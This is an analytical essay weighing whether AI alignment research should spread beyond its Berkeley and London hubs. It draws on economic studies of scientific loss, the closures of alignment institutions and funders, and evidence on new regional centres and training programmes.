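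Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the two losses in German and Austrian science departments, using the Nazi purge of 1933 and Allied bombing in the Second World War. He had already studied the purge's effects on colleagues and doctoral students. This time he measured the output of whole departments, including people who joined decades later.

Bombing makes a good natural experiment because the bombers so often missed. A Progress Forum post, also called *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, notes that only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination. One raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in 1941 hit 25 other cities as well. Whether a department lost its laboratories therefore had little to do with how good it was. The same post gives these figures from the study:

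| | Dismissed scientists | Bombed buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run effect of losing 10 per cent | −0.2 standard deviations | −0.05 standard deviations |
| Long run | output still lower in 1980, when the data end | output higher by 1970 |
| Top-journal papers lost in all | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933–1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944–1980 |

If departments' output follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would take a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. A fall of 0.05 would hardly be noticeable. The bombed departments may have ended up ahead because they rebuilt with newer equipment.

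The departments that lost people did not recover within 47 years. They lost about eight times as many papers as the 1,181 that the dismissed scientists published in top journals over that period. Exile reduced what some of these scientists wrote, but not by enough to explain a gap of this size. Since the colleagues who stayed behind published about as much as before, most of the missing papers must be ones that later recruits would have written. Losing stars did the most damage here too, with the loss of a scientist in the top 5 per cent reducing a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations.

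These totals describe the loss to Germany and Austria, but science as a whole lost less. Einstein, von Neumann and Eugene Wigner continued their work in Princeton. A funder who cares about the whole field should worry more about whether Göttingen's researchers find work elsewhere than about whether Göttingen recovers.

A reader of the post asked whether departments would have recovered faster if the scientists had died of a disease instead of being expelled. Comparing departments with each other controls for whatever put recruits off German universities in general, but a department that had expelled half its staff may have had a particularly bad reputation. An alignment centre that loses people by accident might therefore find it easier to replace them than one whose host drove them out.

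The bombing result may also be too reassuring for fields with expensive equipment. After a severe raid, the University of Cologne's Chemical Institute claimed damages worth only about $300,000 in 2011 dollars. In a more recent study of laboratory disasters by Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler, scientists recovered quickly if they lost only generic equipment (summarized by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition, 2021). Most alignment researchers use laptops and rented computing power, so a fire at LISA would probably set its tenants back by weeks.

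### Rochester after Kodak

When a city's largest employer shrinks, people who work for other employers may suffer too. In 1996 about half of all inventors in Rochester, New York, worked for Kodak, the market leader in camera film. Then digital photography destroyed the demand for film, and the number of Kodak inventors in the city fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007. Moretti calculates that the city's whole technology cluster shrank by 49.2 per cent relative to other cities.

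He looked at inventors who worked for other companies, such as the optics firm Bausch & Lomb, and left out anyone who patented in photography. He compared each person's patents in 1996 and 2007, wherever they lived by then. The output of those who had started in Rochester fell by 18.6 per cent relative to inventors elsewhere, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 30 per cent. The 18.6 per cent is converted from a difference in logarithms of 0.206.

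This is much more than Moretti's main result would predict. At an elasticity of 0.0676, halving a cluster should reduce output per person by only about 4.5 per cent. Perhaps a collapse does more harm than slow growth does good, or perhaps something else went wrong in Rochester, where Xerox, another large employer, was also in trouble. Moretti says that leaving out Xerox's inventors made little difference, and that leaving out Kodak's likely suppliers didn't weaken the result either. Still, nobody can fully separate Kodak's decline from everything else that happened to a single city over 11 years. The usual formulas for uncertainty also work badly when only one city has had the shock, so the true interval could be wider.

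Wiebe's corrections do not settle the matter. None of the ten problems in *Moretti replication published in AER* concerns Rochester, but one could slightly affect the Rochester result. Wiebe shows in the appendix to the comment on Moretti that when several firms own a patent, the code can match its inventors to different firms each time it runs. An inventor on a patent that Kodak shared with another company could count as a Kodak employee in one run and an outsider in the next.

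Moretti's simpler comparison covers everyone who patented in Rochester outside Kodak in each of the two years, rather than following individuals, and shows a fall of only 6 to 9 per cent. He thinks the fall is so small because other local firms hired some of Kodak's best inventors, which raised those firms' average. If he is right, a city with several employers can keep some of the talent that one of them loses.

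### When people lose touch

Networks can fail too, even if everyone keeps their job. Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library. By 1917 it took about 500. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, calculated these delays from the stamps librarians put on each issue. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists barred Germans from most international meetings, and the boycott did not officially end until 1926.

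Scientists' citations to recent work from enemy countries fell by about 85 per cent, relative to citations to work from their own country. Most of them probably hadn't seen the new work. Some may have refused to cite the enemy on principle, but then they should also have stopped citing its older papers, and citations to pre-war work did not fall in the same way.

To test whether this hurt their research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields within the same country. American biochemists had relied on the best work from the other side, while American biologists had relied more on the best work from home. Both groups lived through the same war, but after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. In general, scientists who had relied on the other side's best work also produced less research that earned a Nobel nomination. The results held when chemists,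 many of whom worked on weapons, were excluded, and scientists who had relied on foreign work were no more likely to die. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half.

The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike. So the split created some of the variety that Zollman's sparse networks preserve, but it badly hurt people who had been building on foreign work.

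Researchers can now read a preprint the day it appears, and Iaria and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding the best work among millions of papers. In alignment, however, companies may keep some of the best work private. If Anthropic stopped publishing its interpretability research, a researcher in Leeds who builds on it would be in much the same position as the American biochemists.

War still disrupts collaboration between scientists. Ganguli and Waldinger's *War and Science in Ukraine* reports that after Russia's invasion, Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers, and their collaborations with Russian scientists fell by more than 40 per cent. The war also damaged 22 per cent of Ukraine's top universities, so the fall in papers may also have causes other than lost collaborations.

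### Who helps people start again

Richard Courant, a mathematician at Göttingen, left Germany in 1933 for Cambridge and then New York University. He found the mathematician Fritz John a temporary post in Cambridge, later helped him get a permanent one in Kentucky, and then brought him to New York. Dozens of others wrote to Courant for help.

Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2023), in *Persecution and Escape*, tested how much such contacts mattered, using biographies of every academic of Jewish origin in Germany. They counted two people as connected if they had worked on the same subject in the same city between 1929 and 1933. The law of 1933 exempted some Jewish academics until 1935, and those dismissed earlier often emigrated earlier. Becker and colleagues therefore used the number of a person's colleagues who were dismissed early as an instrumental variable for the number who emigrated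 early. They did this to separate the effect of connections abroad from other reasons well-connected people might have found it easier to leave, such as fame.

Having ten more former colleagues who had left by the start of 1935 raised an academic's chance of emigrating by 1939 by five percentage points. The average academic had about 11 such colleagues. Academics tended to go where these colleagues had gone. Contacts in Britain or the United States made them more likely to go to one of those countries and less likely to go anywhere else. Recent colleagues helped about twice as much as earlier ones. The effect was also larger in the humanities and social sciences, where a stranger's work is harder to judge from a list of publications.

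This is evidence about escape, not about how much research people did afterwards. It does suggest that a second alignment hub would be most useful to displaced researchers if people there already knew them. A former colleague's recommendation may also count for a lot in alignment, because strangers find it hard to judge a newcomer's work. However, the contacts that helped people escape came from working in the same city, and exile then spread them over several countries. Programmes that bring fellows together in Berkeley or London and later send them home could build a similar network, although the ties would weaken with time.

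### Three losses in alignment

Nobody has measured what alignment research loses when part of it fails, but since 2022 the field has lost an institute, a shared office and a major funder.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, when very few academics took AI risk seriously. It closed in April 2024. The university's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and later decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. By its own account, the institute did not close for lack of money.

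Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's best-known researchers carried on elsewhere after it closed. Its AI governance group had already left in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Owain Evans now runs an alignment research group in Berkeley, Stuart Armstrong co-founded the company Aligned AI, Anders Sandberg went to an institute in Stockholm, and Toby Ord stayed at Oxford. If Waldinger's results are a guide, the larger loss may be the people who would have joined later. The institute paid newcomers to spend two years working out what to research, and few places offer that. Protecting the work would not have required a second city, though, since the governance group survived by leaving its host university before the institute closed.

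Lightcone chose to close its shared office in Berkeley in March 2023, having lost faith in the community around it. Oliver Habryka, who led the organisation, said his reasons included the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the community's largest donors. He also said that people close to the community had helped start companies that were now racing to build more powerful AI. Lightcone turned instead to Lighthaven, a conference venue it was renovating in the same city.

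No public record shows where the office's users went, but they could find another desk nearby without moving house. Constellation was already running, and FAR.AI opened another shared office in Berkeley the same year. In a city with only one alignment office, closing it could have ended the local community.

FTX's collapse in November 2022 affected people in many places at once. By that September, its charitable Future Fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety and several other causes. After the collapse, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees also had to worry about money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover it. The Alignment Research Center in Berkeley said it would return its $1.25 million grant.

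Coefficient Giving invited people who had lost FTX grants to apply to it, and other donors offered emergency money. This saved some projects but made the field more dependent on Coefficient Giving, its largest remaining funder. Coefficient Giving was also becoming more cautious, and paused most of its new commitments in this area while it reconsidered its standards. Anthropic, in which FTX had invested about $500 million, fared much better than the grantees because it kept the money. FTX's administrators sold the shares to other investors.

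### What a second city would protect against

| What fails | A second city in the same country | A second city abroad |
|---|---|---|
| A building, or an institution's host | helps, but another office in the same city would too | the same |
| A whole city, for example in an earthquake | helps | helps |
| The largest philanthropic funder | does not help | helps only if the new centre has its own donors |
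| One country's immigration rules | does not help | helps people who can get a visa there |
| A company's safety team, or access to its models | helps little | helps little |

LISA is an ocean away from Berkeley, but it would still suffer if Coefficient Giving stopped making grants. To protect itself, it would need government funding or donors whose wealth comes from other sources.

Immigration rules can change almost overnight. On a Friday in September 2025, the US government announced a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for people applying from abroad. The H-1B is the usual route for skilled workers, and the charge took effect that Sunday, initially for 12 months. Most small organisations could not afford it, since the charge for one person would pay for a basic desk at LISA for ten years. To avoid it, a new centre would have to be outside the United States, in London or Montreal, for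 example, rather than Denver. People already in the country on an H-1B generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new employer, change status or leave. Finding a new employer is much easier in the Bay Area, where several organisations might be hiring, than in a city with only one.

Companies can also end a safety programme without closing any office. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than humans, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. A second OpenAI office in another city would not have prevented this. Leike joined Anthropic, also in San Francisco, within two weeks of resigning. He could easily continue his work because the hub had several employers, but he could not take OpenAI's models or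 computing power with him.

A rough calculation shows that splitting one hub into two reduces the expected loss from failures only if each hub can take in researchers from the other. Suppose that all 600 researchers work in one hub, which has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, and that a failure sets everyone back by five years because they have nowhere to go. The expected annual loss is 0.02 × 5, or 10 per cent of a year's output. If they split into two hubs of 300 with the same risk, failures are twice as common but each affects half as many people, so the expected loss is still 10 per cent. If the surviving hub takes in the displaced researchers and they lose only one year, the expected loss falls to 2 per cent.

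Moretti's elasticity implies that splitting the hub would reduce output by 4.6 per cent, leaving the field with a net gain of about 3.4 per cent. The net gain would be zero if the yearly risk of failure were about 1.15 per cent. These risks and recovery times are invented, but they show that a second hub needs spare desks, money for new arrivals and people who already know those arrivals.

Two hubs also make it much less likely that the field loses everything at once. If each has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.04 per cent. If both depend entirely on one funder, which has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing that year, the chance of losing both rises to about 2 per cent.

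## Who is left out of the hubs, and can new centres bring them in?

Advocates of new centres think many capable people would work on alignment if they could do it from where they live. If so, these extra researchers could make up for the output lost by spreading the field out. By the earlier calculation from Moretti's elasticity, splitting one hub into six would not reduce total output if it brought in 12 per cent more researchers.

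### People who cannot move

Many alignment jobs require people to live in a hub, or strongly favour those who do. A student can easily spend a summer in Berkeley. A 45-year-old software engineer may be just as worried about AI but have a spouse with a career, children in school and a mother who needs care. Advocates argue that the field loses many experienced recruits this way. It may also lose founders, because someone in Dallas with a good plan for testing AI systems could hire locally but may never start without colleagues who take the idea seriously.

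Other people would gladly move but cannot get a visa, or could not afford the first months in London. An office in Denver would not help a researcher in Nairobi who cannot enter the United States. Remote work helps some of them, but time zones make it harder. When it is 9 a.m. in Seoul, it is late afternoon the day before in Berkeley and the middle of the night in London. On a map of AI safety communities, one organiser counted seven in all of Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands, and two in the Arabic-speaking world.

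Chinese universities already do safety research, but they lack contact with people in Berkeley and London more than they lack researchers. Chinese researchers can read LessWrong but seldom meet the people who write on it.

No programme or employer seems to have published how many applicants turn down offers because they would have to relocate. The nearest figure comes from a report by ARENA, which selected 35 people for its 2026 course in London. Eight of them could not attend because of "a mixture of personal circumstances". (Elsewhere, the report gives the number of offers as 30.) Even if we knew each person's reason, we would learn little about permanent moves, because the course lasts five weeks and ARENA pays for housing and food. Counts of refusals also leave out people who don't apply because they know they can't leave home. MATS could get a better measure by asking applicants which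 locations they would accept, since it lets some fellows work remotely if their mentor agrees.

### The case against a new centre

A new centre may mostly attract people who would otherwise have gone to a better one. The people keenest to leave Berkeley for their home towns may also be those with families and ten years' experience, whom newcomers in Berkeley most need as mentors. Advocates of new centres would answer that some of these people will leave Berkeley anyway, and that a local office could keep them in the field.

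Good organisers are also scarce. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), Weronika Żurek's review of talent constraints found the field short of senior mentors, experienced operators, fieldbuilders and grantmakers. Junior researchers may be the least scarce. MATS added a track for founding and field-building in autumn 2026, which suggests it also sees a need for organisers.

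The two problems make each other worse. Suppose a centre needs two organisers, each of whom would otherwise have been worth three hub researchers to the field. Each member adds, on average, *r* − *d* times what a hub researcher does, where *r* is a member's productivity relative to a hub researcher's and *d* is the fraction of members who would otherwise have gone to a hub. If *r* is 0.8, the centre needs 12 members to make up for its organisers' lost work when *d* is 0.3, and 60 when *d* is 0.7.

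A new office may also stay empty, though advocates point out that some cities already have remote employees and student groups who could be the first to work there. One reader of a proposal for new North American hubs thought Boston had been ready for years but Seattle should wait until it had more momentum. That seems sensible, but a funder who always waits for a community to form will not help the cities where one can't form without an office.

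### Starting with a person

Universities that want to build up a field often hire one eminent person and hope that others will follow. McHale, Harold and colleagues (2022), in *Stars as catalysts*, studied how well this worked in Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand. They followed 457 departments from 1996 to 2017 and found 81 that gained their first star from outside. A star had to be in the top 5 per cent of their field by citations within the three countries and stay at least four years. Four years after the star arrived, the department's citation-weighted output, excluding the star's own papers, was 12 to 25 per cent higher than expected.

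A department may hire a star as part of a wider expansion, so McHale and colleagues put more trust in a second comparison. They matched 8,365 scientists already in these departments with similar scientists in departments that had not hired a star. After four years, the star's new colleagues were producing about 6 per cent more than their counterparts. Most of the department's gain therefore probably came from people who joined later, or who would otherwise have left. Scientists who had cited the star's work gained about 40 per cent, but there were only 32 of them.

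Most of the departmental gain came from Denmark. Irish departments had no gain, and in New Zealand output had been rising before the star arrived. But existing staff gained about 5 per cent in all three countries.

Star researchers within 20 years of their first paper helped a department more than older stars did, and the most internationally eminent seemed to help less. McHale and colleagues suggest that younger stars have more reason to form local ties. A new alignment centre might therefore do better with a strong 35-year-old researcher who plans to stay than with a famous one who visits.

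But all of these departments were already producing research. McHale and colleagues left out any department that had a year without a cited paper, and the departments that gained a star typically published about four times as much as those that never gained one. Along with the large gains that Agrawal and colleagues found at mid-ranked departments, this supports adding a leader to a group that is already productive. Montreal has such groups, but many of the other cities on advocates' lists may not.

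### Starting with a building

The Diamond Light Source at Harwell, near Oxford, is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense light for studying materials and molecules. It cost £380 million, according to an earlier version of Helmers and Overman's *My Precious! The Location and Diffusion of Scientific Research* (2017). The government first planned to build it at Daresbury in Cheshire, but chose Harwell in 2000 after heavy lobbying. Helmers and Overman used Daresbury to estimate what would have happened around Harwell without the machine.

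In a summary for LSE Business Review, Helmers and Overman estimate that Diamond led scientists within 25 kilometres to publish about 11 per cent more articles between 2000 and 2010. The older synchrotron that Diamond replaced was at Daresbury, so part of the gap between the two areas may reflect a decline at Daresbury. Papers that did not use Diamond also increased, which Helmers and Overman attribute to nearby scientists learning from each other. But they also found that the area had more scientists, not more productive ones, which could explain the increase without any such learning.

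These were mostly new scientists rather than existing ones who had moved from elsewhere, which is encouraging for a funder because it suggests a low *d*. But Harwell was already a large research campus near a leading university, so Diamond enlarged an existing hub rather than creating one. It also offered scientists a machine they could not buy for themselves, while a shared office in Denver offers only desks. Free computing power, or access to models that outsiders can't normally study, would be a closer equivalent.

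### When a colleague leaves for a hub

A new centre may also lose its best people to Berkeley as soon as they are good enough to get jobs there. In *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity*, Sharoni (2023) studied what happens to the people left behind. Sharoni linked American patents to the online career profiles of about 300,000 inventors, matched inventors who had moved to another city with similar ones who had not, and compared the two groups' former co-inventors.

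People whose colleague had moved filed about 9 per cent more patents a year than the comparison group, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.5 to 16.5 per cent. Their citations rose by about 15 per cent. The gain took around three years to appear. The share with a collaborator in the destination city rose from 4 per cent before the move to 20 per cent afterwards, and 11 per cent then had a collaborator there other than the mover. People who already had collaborators in that city had no measurable gain, which fits Sharoni's explanation that movers give old colleagues access to new people and ideas. The coauthors of stars who died had lost output, but colleagues who move can still keep in touch.

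People do not move at random, though. A successful patent might earn one member of a team a job elsewhere and the others a larger budget. Sharoni argues against this explanation partly by pointing out that the gain was larger after long moves, and when the mover and the person left behind were of the same sex. Both differences are weak evidence, because the difference by distance could easily be chance, and the difference by sex is significant only at the 10 per cent level and only for the number of patents.

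The gain was also larger when the mover joined a bigger cluster, so a researcher who leaves Lisbon for Berkeley may do more for old colleagues than one who moves the other way. But Sharoni followed individuals rather than offices, and a centre of five people that loses its only experienced researcher may close before anyone benefits.

### What training programmes know about their alumni

Whether a new centre adds anyone to the field depends on what its members would have done without it. The same question applies to training programmes, which have had longer to answer it. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of these programmes and found that none had published any comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey they based their results on.

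| Programme | Whom the figure covers | Result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni (46% of those asked) | 78% doing alignment research | none |
| MATS, 2026 notice | alumni who finished before 2025; number surveyed not given | 80% in AI safety or security | none |
| ARENA, 2026 course | all 26 who finished | 6 had jobs lined up, all from before the course | none |
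| BlueDot Impact, 2022 online course | all 342 people offered a place | 5% working on AI safety before, 36% two years later | none |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 website | not stated | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | none |
| AI Safety Camp, outside assessment | participants surveyed and tracked | 5–10% became researchers who otherwise would not have | none |

Low response rates make these figures uncertain. If none of the alumni who didn't answer the 2024 survey, which Richards summarises, worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be about 90. The survey's 78 per cent also includes the 29 per cent of respondents who were doing research independently. MATS also reported that three alumni had gone to work on making AI more capable. The newer figure of 80 per cent comes from a call for applications that doesn't give the number of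 replies. A separate 2025 survey is hard to use because MATS's table gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 83 to 100 per cent, depending on the cohort, while the text below it gives "50–80%+".

BlueDot Impact's current figure, that 25 per cent of its alumni are in "impactful roles", is even vaguer. BlueDot says it has more than 10,000 alumni, so 25 per cent would be at least 2,500 people. Its co-founder Dewi Erwan estimated in October 2026 that two to three thousand people in total worked full time on making AI go well, and BlueDot alumni would have to be most or all of them. Either the 25 per cent applies only to recent graduates, or "impactful roles" includes many jobs outside AI safety.

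BlueDot's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* is much more useful. It estimates that 18 students were working on AI safety when they applied and 123 by early 2024. Of the 105 who had switched, 85 had already said they wanted to enter the field. BlueDot thinks most of the other 20 would not be in it without the course. Those 20 are about 6 per cent of the students, within the range estimated for AI Safety Camp. At £440 a student, the course cost about £7,500 for each of them. These estimates are judgements based on application forms and surveys, and someone with no plans in 2022 might well have changed their mind without the course when ChatGPT came out that November.

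The gap between 80 per cent for MATS and 36 per cent for BlueDot's course does not show that MATS works twice as well, partly because MATS is far more selective. BlueDot gave places to 76 per cent of applicants in 2022, while MATS and ARENA gave places to about 5 per cent in 2026. If 70 per cent of MATS fellows and 15 per cent of BlueDot's students would have entered the field anyway, then MATS added 10 percentage points and BlueDot 21. If those figures were 40 and 30 per cent, MATS added 40 points and BlueDot only six. The published results are consistent with both cases. The programmes also differ in length, format and whether people take part from home.

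Thomas-Walters notes that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might have found another way in. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme aims to speed up the strongest candidates and can accept that some placements would have happened anyway. He added that 78 per cent of surveyed alumni thought their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably". Even so, getting a good researcher to work a year sooner is valuable in a field that expects to have little time.

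Thomas-Walters suggests that several programmes pool their data on applicants who narrowly missed out, because each programme has too few of them alone. Even the pooled data would not show whether employers would have filled the same jobs anyway. If an engineer from Atlanta takes a job that an equally good applicant would have filled, the field has not grown. New centres have the same problem unless their members start organisations or bring skills that employers could not find.

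### Lisbon, Singapore and New York

Several centres have opened outside the Bay Area and London, but there is little public evidence on how well they are doing. The founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub came from abroad, noticed that Portugal had no such centre, and found local people to help start one. By the founder's account, many people who had been there all along got in touch once the hub existed, because they "just needed somewhere to go". The hub was still preparing its first fellowship at the time, so this is only evidence that people were interested.

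The Singapore AI Safety Hub also began with a founder from abroad and a local partner. In New York, Collider describes itself as the city's first workspace devoted to social impact and AI safety, and hosted BlueDot Impact's *State of AI Safety 2026*, an evening of short talks. None of the three centres seems to have published what it costs, how many researchers use it regularly, or what those researchers would otherwise be doing. The centres show that one or two determined people can open one in a new city, but it is too early to say whether strong research follows.

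An older case suggests that attracting people to a new centre is easier than giving them a lasting reason to stay. In early 2022, many people in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to the alignment field, moved temporarily to the Bahamas. FTX, which had its headquarters there, offered some of them housing and office space. People will evidently move to an unlikely place if a funder makes it easy and their friends are going. When FTX collapsed that November, they no longer had a reason to be there.

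### Sending organisers out

The founder of the Lisbon hub wants to repeat the method elsewhere. An experienced organiser would spend three to six months in a city with no AI safety centre, bringing a budget and a written guide covering tasks from finding a venue to running a first course. A local person would own the project from the start and receive a competitive local salary. After leaving, the organiser would check in every week or two. Candidate cities include Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta, where a community exists only as a WhatsApp group. The founder would also like a group in every EU country. Seven don't have one, and the founder thinks Estonia and Romania are the most likely of these to get one.

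The founder expects each organiser to start three or four centres a year, which works only if most visits last closer to three months than six. This approach would need few organisers, who are scarce, and the founder would consider it a success if half the centres survived. One sceptical reader replied that a centre depends on local knowledge and contacts, which a visitor lacks, and that it would be simpler to give existing groups more advice and support. Evidence from universities somewhat supports this objection. McHale and colleagues counted only stars who stayed at least four years, and the benefits to the stars' colleagues grew throughout that time. If local ties matter most, the choice of local leader will matter more than the visitor.

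A writer who lives in both London and Beijing proposes a residential programme at a Chinese university, modelled on the Schwarzman Scholars at Tsinghua. Participants would live, study and do research together. The programme could also admit people from poorer countries who struggle to get Western visas. The writer is unsure whether it is feasible or would have any political support.

A grant may be a cheaper way to bring some people into the field than a new centre. BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. This could pay for the engineer in Atlanta to retrain, though it would not provide colleagues or guarantee a job nearby.

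The Lisbon founder's targets for each new centre are a fellowship with at least ten graduates, at least ten regulars at its events, and at least five local people who win places on further programmes or get jobs in AI safety. Some of those five will probably leave for London or San Francisco. That could still be good for the field, but a funder should also ask how many of them had applied to a hub before the centre opened.
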